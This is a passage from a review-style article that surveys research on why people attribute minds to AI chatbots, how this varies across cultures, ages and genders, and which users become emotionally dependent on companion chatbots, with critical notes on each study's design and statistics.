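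*Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* cites earlier findings that people with a high need for closure had more negative attitudes towards AI, and that discomfort with ambiguity was associated with negative attitudes towards robots. This doesn't contradict the robot study, because someone could see a mind in a machine and dislike it for that reason. But a strong need for certainty doesn't reliably predict that someone will become fond of a chatbot, and none of these traits yet reliably identifies the users who will see a mind in one.

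### Does knowing how a language model works make a difference?

The three-factor theory suggests that the need to understand and control a machine should make people see a mind in it, as *Mirages* (2023), a paper on dialogue systems, points out. Fabes and colleagues state that users who understand chatbots as statistical language models respond differently from those who treat them as conscious, but the study they cite dates from 2008, long before modern language models existed.

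In a more relevant experiment, reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video explained how language models generate text. Another presented the models as tools and described the tasks they suit. The third presented them as potential companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

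The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 across the other three groups. The video about the mechanism did not lower the rating. People who saw no video gave an average of 2.44.

Yet the explanation did make people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted. Those who watched it rated their confidence at 5.15, compared with 4.70 among those who saw no video and 5.39 among those who saw the tool video. If people see a mind in a chatbot because they don't feel in control of it, this extra confidence should have reduced how much of a mind they saw in it.

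Chen and colleagues ran a second study nine months later with 604 people, and the companion video again raised the ratings. This time participants also answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious AI system that gave some self-contradictory replies. Those who had watched the mechanism video were less likely to rely on those replies. They seem to have learned something useful about how language models behave, though their view of what the models are did not change.

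However, the ratings had limited room to fall. Emotional capacities averaged only 1.75 in the first study, so most people already doubted that language models had feelings. Cognitive capacities averaged 4.60, but these included "doing computations" and "remembering things", and a lesson on language models gives people no reason to deny that they compute. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that a short explanation doesn't make sceptical people more sceptical, but much weaker evidence about how it would affect someone who firmly believes that a chatbot loves them.

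A five-minute video also does not make anyone an expert. Comparing engineers with everyone else would test deeper knowledge, but engineers also differ from other people in their interests and in how they use chatbots. Even deep knowledge may be hard to apply, since knowing that a model generates text from statistical patterns does not let anyone work out what it will say about their divorce. An engineer trying to predict the reply may still find it easiest to consider what the chatbot "thinks" the question is about. *Position* (2024), a paper criticising claims about human-level AI, distinguishes this metaphorical use of human terms from attributing emotions and intelligence to a machine, but a questionnaire may not always separate the two.

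People can also forget what they know about how a language model works while they are talking to it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats AI researcher Murray Shanahan's advice to step back periodically and recall how these systems work, which would be unnecessary if understanding them once were enough.

### Chatbots are fluent but hard to predict

The gadgets in the early experiments were puzzling because they behaved erratically. A chatbot is easier to use, since it needs no manual and nearly always answers the question in clear sentences. But its exact responses are very hard to predict. It may give two different answers to the same question, refuse a harmless request or invent a book that does not exist.

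Effectance could therefore lead people to anthropomorphise chatbots less than a faulty printer, if what matters is getting a machine to do what they want, or more, if what matters is foreseeing exactly what it will do. Chatbots' fluency is a separate reason to see a mind in them. *The imaginary nature of human-AI relationships* treats difficulty in predicting a machine as one cause of anthropomorphism and humanlike cues as another, and for chatbots those cues are mainly linguistic, emotional and relational. A user who thinks a chatbot has intentions might be responding to either cause.

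Researchers have begun to stretch the concept of effectance motivation, the need to understand and control a machine, to cover helpful machines as well as baffling ones. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a systematic review, links it to "adaptive scaffolding", help that the chatbot adjusts to the child, rather than to erratic behaviour. Such help may well encourage children to anthropomorphise. But if both helpful and baffling machines engage effectance motivation, the theory can explain almost any result and predicts very little.

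The other half of the account, the incentive to predict, applies more easily to chatbots. *Position* argues that pressure to demonstrate competence with AI encourages anthropomorphism. An employee whose boss expects good results from a chatbot has much the same incentive as the participants whom Waytz and colleagues paid to predict a robot's behaviour.

A direct test, which none of the experiments described here ran, would keep a chatbot's fluency constant and vary only how consistent its answers are. If effectance leads people to see a mind in a machine, users of the erratic version should see more of one. They would probably attribute intentions to it more than feelings, because intentions are more useful for predicting what something will do.

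### What a disclosure would have to supply

If people assume a machine has a mind in order to predict what it will do, telling them "this is an AI" will change that assumption only if it helps them predict the machine better. The cook already knew she was using an AI when she called it lazy. A notice repeating that fact would not explain why the oven temperature disappeared, and a notice that the chatbot has no feelings would contradict her explanation without replacing it. It would be more useful to tell her that chatbots sometimes leave out details, that asking again may produce a different answer, and that she should check temperatures against a cookbook. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that even this might change how much she relies on the chatbot more than what she believes about its mind.

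Banks and Li's experiment comes close to testing the effect of simply telling people that an AI has no mind. They gave 46 people one of two descriptions of a Replika companion called Jackie before a 15-minute chat. One described Jackie as thoughtful and emotional. The other described a program that draws on a database and simulates warmth "without any mind or emotion behind it". The second description attributed both sharp and pleasant answers to programming, which explains an answer after the fact but doesn't help the user predict whether the next one will be sharp or pleasant.

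Participants rated the minds of AI systems in general before the chat and Jackie's mind afterwards. The groups did not differ significantly in how much their ratings changed, for either agency or experience. The differences were in the expected direction, and with only 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

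## How do culture, age and gender change the tendency?

Culture seems to affect how much people anthropomorphise AI, though countries do not divide neatly into East and West. Findings on age and gender are inconsistent. Young people use chatbots for company far more than older people do, but there is little evidence that young people see more of a mind in them.

### East Asian and Western attitudes to chatbot friends

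Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine ran two studies with 1,659 participants in total, as Setionago (2025) reports in *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*. The first compared 419 students of East Asian descent with 256 of European descent, all at one Canadian university. The students rated how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a friend, a stranger or a chatbot.

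The students then read a text exchange between "Participant A" and a partner. The wording was the same for everyone, but the researchers told some that the partner was a chatbot and others that it was another participant. The researchers also said that Participant A had felt emotionally connected to the partner and could imagine a lasting friendship. The students rated how much they approved and how unnerved they felt.

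Both groups preferred people to chatbots, but the gap was smaller among East Asian students. The table gives each gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Gap between people and chatbots | East Asian descent | European descent |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy talking to a friend more than a chatbot | 1.60 | 2.85 |
| Would enjoy talking to a stranger more than a chatbot | 0.23 | 0.99 |
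| Approved more when the partner was human | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| Felt more unnerved when the partner was a chatbot | 0.62 | 0.99 |

East Asian students born outside Canada expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than those born in Canada did, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

The second study compared 360 adults in the United States, 310 in Japan and 314 in China. Chinese participants expected to enjoy a conversation with a chatbot more than one with a stranger, while Americans preferred the stranger. Chinese participants also approved about equally of Participant A's bond with a chatbot and with a person, while Americans approved more of the bond with a person (0.60).

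The Japanese results were more mixed. Japanese participants liked the idea of talking to a chatbot themselves, relative to talking to a person, more than Americans did. But when they judged someone else's bond with a chatbot, the gap between their ratings of chatbots and people did not differ significantly from the Americans'.

Nobody in either study talked to a chatbot. People can be wrong about what they will enjoy, so the cultural difference might shrink or disappear in a real conversation.

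### Animism, exposure or response style

Folk, Wu and Heine's explanation is that East Asians anthropomorphise technology more. Chinese and Japanese participants both scored higher than Americans on an eight-item scale the researchers wrote, and in a mediation analysis those scores accounted for part of the difference in expected enjoyment. The researchers had registered this prediction in advance, which makes the result better evidence than their first study. In that study, general anthropomorphism did not explain the difference, and they got a positive result only after singling out one question, about whether the average robot has consciousness. Both analyses are correlational, so expecting enjoyment could instead lead people to anthropomorphise.

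A common explanation for why East Asians might anthropomorphise technology more is animism, the belief that natural things and objects have spirits. Shinto holds that spirits inhabit parts of nature, and some Buddhist traditions teach that mountains and rivers can attain Buddhahood. Western religions usually draw a sharper line between humans and everything else. *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance* uses animism to explain why Chinese participants anthropomorphised a service robot more than Americans did. According to *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks*, researchers have often made the same argument about Korea and Japan.

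Folk, Wu and Heine measured animist beliefs, and their results only partly support this explanation. The two groups of students in Canada differed in their attitudes to chatbots but not in animism. In the second study, Chinese and Japanese participants held more animist beliefs than Americans. But when the researchers analysed the possible explanations together, anthropomorphism of technology always helped to explain the difference in expected enjoyment, while animism only sometimes did. A questionnaire about beliefs would miss habits of thought that an old religious tradition may have left in people who no longer hold its beliefs.

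Another explanation is exposure to advanced technology. Robots help care for elderly people in Japan, and the Chinese social chatbot Xiaoice has had over 600 million registered users. Chinese participants reported more exposure than Americans. Japanese participants did not, yet they still anthropomorphised technology more than Americans, so exposure can't explain the Japanese result. However, the researchers measured exposure with only one question.

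The difference could also come partly from how people use rating scales. If East Asian participants tended to avoid the ends of the scale, they would give lower ratings to the most popular option, a friend, and higher ratings to the least popular, a chatbot. The same habit would raise their anthropomorphism scores if most people answer such questions near the bottom of the scale. East Asian participants were not more enthusiastic about everything, since they generally expected to enjoy talking to friends and strangers less than Western participants did.

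However, avoiding the ends of a scale doesn't change the order in which people rank things, so it can't explain why Chinese participants put the chatbot above the stranger while Americans did the reverse. The Chinese result is therefore harder to dismiss than the Japanese one.

### Conversations with a chatbot in ten countries

For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues recruited 200 people in the United States and 100 each in Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Brazil. Participants chatted in their own language for about four minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. They knew it was an AI, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim human characteristics.

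Even so, 68% rated the chatbot as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious. Probably fewer than 75% had thought about whether it was conscious. When the researchers asked participants to explain in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, and about a third mentioned how well the conversation flowed.

The average rating was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea, on a scale from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike). Animist traditions do not predict this pattern, since Japan and South Korea are in the lower group, while mostly Muslim Egypt and mostly Catholic Mexico are in the higher one.

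The researchers identified these groups after seeing the results, so another sample might divide differently. They also checked whether ratings rose with a country's cultural distance from the United States. The correlation was 0.52, but with only ten countries it would have to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant.

The experiment did not include China because the model was not accessible there, yet China is where Folk, Wu and Heine found their strongest evidence for a cultural difference.

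### Where humanlike design raised trust and engagement

In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied the chatbot itself. They recruited 400 people in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They changed two features independently, which produced four versions of the chatbot:

- **Design.** The more humanlike design had a name and a human emoji, replied at varying speeds and wrote informally. The other had a robot emoji and a neutral, consistent style.
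- **Sociability.** The more sociable chatbot was warm, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user. The other kept to facts and tasks.

Across all six countries, people rated the version with both humanlike features 0.39 points more humanlike than the version with neither, but no more intelligent, competent or conscious. They also sent it more messages, although that version also wrote more, which may have encouraged them to reply.

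To measure trust, the researchers gave each participant 100 points, worth real money, and let them send any number to the chatbot. The chatbot received triple that number and decided how many points to return. Participants sent almost exactly the same number to the most and least humanlike versions, and the researchers could rule out a difference as large as 0.2 standard deviations. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people trust a system they consider competent and on their side, and that a friendly manner did not change either opinion.

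The most humanlike version of the chatbot produced a statistically significant increase in anthropomorphism in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan, although the abstract reports an increase in every country. With only about 100 people per version in each country, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Egyptians and Indians had also rated the ordinary chatbot highly in the first experiment, which left less room for an increase. That can't be the whole explanation, since Brazilians had rated it highly too and Japanese participants had not.

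Brazil had the clearest positive results. Brazilians who talked to a more humanlike chatbot were keener to use it again, were more likely to see it as a friend and said they trusted it more. In Japan, people who got the humanlike design without the warm manner were less keen to use the chatbot again, trusted it less and were less likely to see it as a friend. Perhaps they found a human name and emojis insincere in a chatbot that otherwise kept to the facts.

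These national results are tentative. The researchers compared three versions with the least humanlike one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. If humanlike design had no effect, about five would still look significant by chance. The conversations were also short and mundane, so they are a poor guide to how much a Brazilian or Japanese user would trust a chatbot during a divorce.

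### "East" and "West" are poor categories

Japanese participants scored higher than Americans on anthropomorphism of technology in general, but Japan was among the countries with lower ratings after participants talked with a chatbot. These results are compatible because a general tendency to see minds in machines is different from an opinion of one chatbot. The second experiment suggests that some Japanese users would dislike a more humanlike design, although a company that read only the first result might expect them to welcome it.

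India also doesn't fit a two-way division well. *Imagining Others’ Minds* cites a study in which adults in both India and China scored higher than Americans on the IDAQ, the standard questionnaire for trait anthropomorphism. If the two groups of countries are a fair guide, Indians also rated GPT-4o as more humanlike than people in Japan and South Korea did. The evidence here for Africa comes from 100 people in Nigeria and 500 in Egypt, all recruited through survey panels, and neither sample can represent the continent.

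A Gallup survey also found wide differences within the West. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. (*Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (Antipov, 2026) gives the number as 15,925 and the dates as 28 May to 21 August.) Almost half of Australian respondents with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

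Daily use of AI did not follow the usual division either. It was almost 40% in Brazil and about 35% in both Japan and Italy, but only 20% in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Gallup asked about use and relationship quality, not whether people thought the AI had a mind.

### Young people use companions more

In the Gallup survey, 82% of young people had used AI to look something up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, surveyed adolescents and young adults in 11 countries and similarly found that more than a third had an AI companion, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). Most of those who had one said they could open up to it more easily than to certain friends or family members.

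Both figures are far above Pew's finding that 7% of Americans under 30 use chatbots for companionship. The surveys covered different countries and ages, and respondents may have understood "companion" differently. Someone who chats to an AI when bored might say in one survey that it has been a companion and in another that they do not use it for companionship.

AI companions don't seem to have replaced friends for most of these young people. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for company, but Gallup could not tell whether the AI replaced human relationships or added to them.

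### Do they see more of a mind in a chatbot?

The three-factor theory predicts that children will anthropomorphise more than adults, since they know less about machines. *Imagining Others' Minds* provides some related evidence, finding that children who engaged in more role play also anthropomorphised more. But role play makes a child's beliefs harder to measure. A girl who says her teddy bear is hungry may know that it isn't, and she could treat a chatbot the same way. Researchers therefore need to ask both whether the chatbot is sad and whether it is *really* sad.

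*Anthropomorphism in AI Companion Communities* (Mubashir, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) analysed posts from three popular Reddit forums about AI companions and found that adults anthropomorphised chatbots more than teenagers did. For these two age groups, the available evidence doesn't support the idea that younger people see more of a mind in AI. People who expressed positive emotions, especially joy, also anthropomorphised more, and this link was stronger in adults.

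The people who post in these forums are unusual, which could explain the age difference. Chatbots are ordinary to many teenagers, so a teenager may join out of curiosity or because friends have, while an adult who joins may be more devoted to a particular companion. If so, adults in the forums would anthropomorphise more than teenagers there even if adults in general did not. Posts also measure belief imperfectly, since someone who writes "she was upset with me" may only be following the forum's conventions.

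Schimmelpfennig and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting from the general population. Ratings of humanlikeness rose with age and then fell. Their equation predicts a peak in the late forties, about half a point above its prediction for a 20-year-old. Since they compared people of different ages at one time, the pattern could reflect differences between generations rather than the effects of growing older.

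Whether older adults anthropomorphise more than younger ones depends on what researchers measure. Older adults' ratings of humanlikeness fell after the peak, but Dacey and Coane's test of automatic responses to animal faces gave more robust results in older people. In *CompanionSim* (2026), American participants rated chatbots with and without companion-like behaviour. This behaviour lowered older participants' ratings of humanlikeness more than younger participants' ratings. Older users may find friendly chatter less human than a plain answer.

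### Women and men

Mubashir and colleagues found that women anthropomorphised their AI companions more than men did, but the general-population experiment found no significant difference between women and men. In *CompanionSim*, companion-like behaviour made women rate chatbots as less humanlike, likable and trustworthy, while men's ratings did not change significantly.

These results don't necessarily conflict. Women who post in a companion forum have mostly chosen to be there, and many women who dislike such chatbots will have stayed away, whereas *CompanionSim* could include them. A woman's opinion of AI companions may therefore depend much more on whether she has sought one out than on her gender.

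Another experiment, reported in *Why should I use social chatbots?*, found that the effect of humanlike design on people's wish to use a chatbot did not vary significantly with age or gender. Its 180 participants rated chatbots with either humanlike or generic names and appearances. But the test was weak because participants barely noticed the difference, rating the humanlike versions at 3.62 for anthropomorphism and the generic ones at 3.56.

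It is also unclear whether men or women use AI companions more. Women are slightly more likely than men to use chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew figures cited in O'Sullivan's *AI as a secret confidant* (2026). *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found that Reddit's AI companion forums attract younger, more male and more emotionally avoidant users than forums about human relationships, such as dating and marriage. Coppolillo's *Gendered pathways in AI companionship* (2026) found substantial participation by women in AI companion communities. The two findings about forums can both be true, because companion forums may have many female members and still be more male than relationship forums.

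### Who is harmed more is a separate question

Pew found that companionship use was seven times as common among adults under 30 as among those aged 65 and over. If chatbots harmed the same small share of companion users at every age, a young adult would be seven times as likely as an older one to be harmed. That would be a reason to direct help towards young people, but it would not mean that each young user was more vulnerable. Ruth, the widowed bookkeeper, is in the age group least likely to use a chatbot for company, but she uses one every evening, so her age group's low rate of use is a poor guide to her own risk.

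The surveys of young people come closer to measuring harm, but they can't establish its cause. Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness in the Gallup study. Gallup's researchers warned that loneliness might lead people to AI, AI might affect their social lives, or something else might explain both. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a link between how American children use chatbots and their mental health. The same three explanations remain possible there without an experiment, or at least a study that follows the same children over time.

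Evidence on the benefits is limited too. Antipov describes a University of British Columbia experiment in which talking to other students reduced students' loneliness by about 9%, and talking to a chatbot by about 2%. *When, why and for whom do social chatbots provide feelings* (Folk, 2025), a doctoral dissertation from the same university, compares AI companions to "social junk food" that satisfies people briefly but leaves them less fulfilled in the long run. In the cultural comparison, Folk did not test whether this long-term effect is greater in China, Japan or the United States.

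Teenagers who see less of a mind in a chatbot might not be protected by that either, since they can know that a companion is artificial and still be distressed by it. Laws that give minors extra protection therefore don't depend on showing that minors anthropomorphise more than adults. But if Mubashir and colleagues are right about adults, companies should not assume that only children need protection. Differences within each group, such as personality and attachment style, may matter more than age or nationality.

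## Which users become over-attached?

Dependence on a chatbot is more common among people who have high attachment anxiety, use chatbots heavily, or turn to them for company or escape. Dependent users are not always lonely, nor are they always the users who attribute the most mind to the chatbot. Almost all of this evidence is correlational, so researchers know more about who is dependent than about how they became so.

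### Feeling connected is different from being dependent

According to Fabes and colleagues, Dunigan Folk's research team found that people who anthropomorphise more also feel more socially connected after talking to a chatbot. Folk's dissertation on social chatbots has a chapter on the same question. Fabes and colleagues do not say how strong the link is, so it may be too weak to identify which individual users will feel more connected.

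Even a strong link would not show that these people come to harm, because someone can feel close to a chatbot for ten minutes and never open it again. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* describes dependence in terms of how much a person relies on the chatbot to manage distress and whether they keep control of their use.

Researchers often measure dependence with scales of problematic use. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) defines problematic use as use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with other parts of life. Typical signs are preoccupation, discomfort when the system is unavailable, and neglect of work or friends.

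Problematic use is an imperfect measure of over-attachment, because the scales for it come from research on internet and gaming addiction and can miss the emotional side. A student who can't stop asking ChatGPT for help with essays could get a high score without being fond of it. The review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* covers eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence on AI, of which five used addiction frameworks and only three measured dependence as an emotional bond.

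Strong attachment also occurs in people who are doing fairly well. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who chatted with AI for social purposes, and sorted them into five groups by how they related to AI. The most attached group, about 30 people, was the least lonely, averaging 2.63 on a seven-point loneliness scale. The group that treated AI most like an object was the loneliest, averaging 4.05. But group membership accounted for only 4% of the variation in loneliness, and Sahandi and Banks did not compare the groups on dependence.

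They also conclude that people can bond deeply with an AI without attributing a mind to it. The most attached group averaged 3.94 out of 7 when rating whether their AI could feel, just below the midpoint, though the group could include both firm believers and firm sceptics. Their average was still the highest of the five groups, and the least attached group averaged 1.13. More attached people seem more inclined to believe that a chatbot has feelings, but the belief doesn't seem necessary for attachment.

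### A four-week trial with 981 people

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI tested whether the kind of chatbot conversation affects dependence. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks. They randomly varied two things:

- **Mode.** Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice.
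- **Conversation.** Participants had personal conversations, non-personal conversations or open-ended ones.

Combining the two gives nine groups of about 109 people. The trial produced more than 300,000 messages, or roughly 11 per participant per day.

Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use. They detected no significant effect of mode or conversation type on any of these. Their analysis of the conversations did find differences between the groups, so the assignments had changed how people and the chatbot talked.

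The revised abstract reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions. It is therefore not safe to design a chatbot around the claim, in OpenAI's earlier summary of the research, that non-personal conversations tend to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy use.

With about 327 people using each mode, the trial had a good chance of detecting a fairly small difference between any two modes (a little over 0.2 standard deviations). But everyone used a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether chatbot use itself makes people lonely or dependent. Four weeks may also be too short for some people to become dependent.

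Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Heavy use may have harmed them, or something else may have led to both the heavy use and the worse outcomes. Somebody going through a divorce, for example, might talk to a chatbot for hours and also feel lonelier than other people. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random, such as ten minutes or an hour a day.

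Emotional dependence and problematic use were also higher among participants who trusted the chatbot more or felt more socially attracted to it. OpenAI adds that people with a stronger tendency towards attachment in their relationships were more likely to experience negative effects, as were those who viewed the AI as a friend that could fit into their personal life. OpenAI acknowledges that the trial can't show whether these factors caused the outcomes. Some links may also be partly circular, since people who have come to depend on a chatbot will probably say they like and trust it.

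### Dependent users who are not lonely

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 adults who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. Only about 12% had started using one for companionship. The most common reason was curiosity about the technology, at 31%.

How long people chatted was only weakly correlated with how lonely they were (0.10). In a statistical model that explained about half of the variation in loneliness, the strongest predictors were neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions) and having a small social network. Time with the chatbot was more closely related to problematic use, which correlated with both session length (0.30) and frequency of use (0.34).

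Liu and colleagues then sorted users into seven types with a clustering algorithm, which groups people with similar answers. The table shows how many standard deviations each type was above or below the average user.

| Type of user | Share of users | Loneliness | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate | 23.0% | −0.63 | −0.28 |
| Fulfilled dependent | 18.3% | −0.24 | +0.75 |
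| Lonely light | 14.6% | +0.60 | 0.00 |
| Lonely moderate | 13.6% | +0.68 | +0.59 |
| AI-wary light | 11.9% | −0.54 | −1.00 |
| Socially challenged frequent | 10.9% | +0.70 | +0.14 |
| Disengaged light | 7.7% | −0.01 | −0.56 |

"Fulfilled dependent" users had the highest average problematic use but were slightly less lonely than the average user. They had long sessions and strong emotional engagement with their chatbots, and reported that chatbots had improved their dealings with other people. "Lonely moderate" users had similar levels of problematic use but few social connections, and they preferred chatbots to humans. Two other lonely types had roughly average problematic use.

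It is debatable whether fulfilled dependent users need help. Liu and colleagues compare them to devoted gamers who benefit socially from their hobby, and don't list them among the types most vulnerable to harm. If people have friends and enjoy their evenings with a chatbot, a high score on an addiction scale may not mean much. But these users judged their own social lives, and people who find it hard to stop may be in trouble if the chatbot changes or disappears. A one-time survey can't show what happens to them later.

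The types also overlap. The silhouette score measures how clearly people belong in their own group, on a scale from −1 to 1. Here it was −0.04, so many users would have fitted another type about as well. Liu and colleagues also chose seven types partly because seven were easy to interpret. Another sample might well produce different types, but the finding that some people have high problematic use without being lonely does not depend on the exact boundaries between types.

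### Attachment anxiety and avoidance

*People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* (Petrova, 2025) describes a survey by Shupeng Heng and Ziwan Zhang of 504 Chinese adults who had used conversational AI. Those with more attachment anxiety, or fear of abandonment, had stronger emotional bonds with AI and more problematic use. In a mediation analysis, the emotional bond accounted for part of the link between attachment anxiety and problematic use.

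Attachment anxiety strongly predicted problematic use among people who anthropomorphised AI a lot, but was not a significant predictor among those who did so only a little. Anxiously attached people in both groups tended to form emotional bonds with AI, but the tendency was much stronger in the first group.

Heng and Zhang's measure of "anthropomorphic tendency" included the statement "I think AI is alive". Agreeing with that is closer to mind attribution than to trait anthropomorphism, which also covers animals and nature. The survey therefore doesn't show that anxious people who anthropomorphise animals or nature are at particular risk. It also can't establish whether the belief or the attachment came first, because people who are already attached to a chatbot may start to see it as alive.

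*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes a similar pattern in 666 Chinese users of AI companions. People who saw their AI as more humanlike reported more problematic dependence, and the link was stronger in those who were lonelier. Attachment anxiety had much the same effect. But loneliness did not strengthen the link on platforms designed for companionship, so the result may not apply to apps such as Replika.

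Anxious people are not the only ones who get close to chatbots. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026), in *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, surveyed 277 active users of AI companions about intimacy, meaning a sense of sharing feelings with the AI and getting a caring response. The relationship between loneliness and intimacy varied with attachment style:

- Among securely attached users, who are comfortable with closeness, lonelier people reported *less* intimacy with the AI.
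- Among avoidant users, who usually keep their distance, lonelier people reported more.
- Among ambivalent users, who alternate between wanting closeness and withdrawing, lonelier people also reported more.
- Among anxious users, the results were mixed.

Ciriello and colleagues suggest that avoidant people can tolerate closeness with a chatbot because they control it. Lin and Hou (2026) interviewed seven students for *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, and one gave a similar explanation, admitting that ChatGPT might serve as a crutch to avoid being vulnerable to another person. Seven interviews can't show how common this motive is.

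Loneliness did not predict anthropomorphism in Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial. The opposite patterns in secure and avoidant users could help explain this, although those patterns were in intimacy, which is a different outcome from anthropomorphism.

All these studies asked about attachment to other people. In May 2025, researchers at Waseda University in Japan published a scale for attachment to AI, the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale. According to Cosmos' *Is your chatbot your friend?*, the researchers ran two pilot studies and then surveyed 265 people. Nearly three-quarters sought advice from AI, and about 39% saw it as a constant, dependable presence in their lives.

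That 39% is not an estimate of how many people are over-attached, since a person could also call a calendar app a constant, dependable presence. The scale will be more useful if researchers give it to the same people repeatedly to see whether anxiety about human relationships leads to attachment to AI.

Neuroticism may also be a risk factor. Petrova (2025), in *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots*, reports a study in which the bond rested more on habit and trust than on deep emotion. Huang and Lan (2025), in *Personality Meets the Machine*, found that neuroticism and openness to new experiences both affected how much intimacy Chinese users of companion apps perceived. Neurotic people and anxiously attached people both worry a lot, so studies of the two traits may partly measure the same thing.

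### Does loneliness come before dependence or after it?

*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* notes that studies have repeatedly linked loneliness and attachment insecurity with AI use or dependence, but do not show which came first. Lonely people may turn to chatbots and become dependent, dependent people may neglect their friends and become lonely, or both may happen to the same person. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), whose experiments varied how the chatbot behaved, raise the possibility that AI companionship creates more demand for itself.

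Suh and colleagues surveyed the same 114 American adults in June 2024 and August 2025. Both surveys measured loneliness, and the second also measured problematic AI use. Problematic use had a correlation of 0.29 with loneliness in 2025, but only 0.03 with loneliness in 2024.

This pattern fits the idea that loneliness accompanies or follows problematic use better than the idea that long-standing loneliness causes it. But people's loneliness may have changed in 14 months, and a recent loss of company could still drive them to a chatbot. The sample of 114 people was also small, so a measured correlation of 0.03 is compatible with a true one from about −0.15 to 0.21.

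The same participants had earlier taken part in a five-week experiment in which one group used AI for at least ten minutes a day in social and emotional situations, such as talking through personal struggles, and the other used AI as usual. A year later, the groups did not differ significantly in problematic use, dependence or loneliness after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Before that correction, the first group was lonelier. Five weeks of emotional conversations probably didn't cause large lasting harm, but the study could have missed a moderate effect.

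People's motives were a better guide to problematic use than their earlier loneliness. In August 2024, participants said how far they used AI for each of four reasons. The correlations with problematic use a year later were:

- 0.51 for social reasons, such as relieving loneliness
- 0.43 for escape from stress or responsibility
- 0.42 for entertainment
- 0.31 for practical purposes, such as finding information

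In the Replika trial, too, wanting company was a better predictor than loneliness, though of anthropomorphism and not of problematic use.

Suh and colleagues also found that problematic use correlated more strongly with using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties (0.69) than with how often people used it (0.44). In their mediation analysis, this emotional use accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and problematic use, while frequency accounted for 22%.

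The 0.69 probably exaggerates the risk of emotional use. The researchers measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey with overlapping questions, since turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety is one of the signs of problematic use. They also measured problematic use only once, at the end. Some participants may already have had a problem when they described their motives, in which case the motives were not an early sign.

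Few participants had a serious problem. Only seven of the 114 scored above the midpoint of the problematic-use scale, and none averaged as high as "somewhat agree". The study mostly shows which ordinary users have slightly more trouble than others, and different factors may predict severe dependence.

One study suggests that people come to relate to a new chatbot much as they do to the one they already use. For *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues surveyed 303 users of AI companions, then had 110 of them talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their views of it began to converge with their views of their own companions. If that also happens outside a study, a dependent user who switches to a plainer chatbot may soon treat it much like the old one.

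### Older and younger users

Two studies give reasons to worry about older users. In Suh and colleagues' follow-up, age was the only personal characteristic that significantly predicted problematic use, with a correlation of 0.31. In Ciriello and colleagues' attachment survey, older adults reported more intimacy with AI companions even when they were less lonely. However, the review *Conversational AI and Personal Growth* describes younger adults as more vulnerable to emotional dependence.

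These findings may concern different people. Only four of Suh and colleagues' participants were over 65 and only three were under 26, so their result applies mainly to people between those ages. Older people who have sought out an AI companion are unusual, because few people their age use one. Neither study is good evidence on whether a typical teenager is at more risk than a typical pensioner.

### Depression and other clinical conditions

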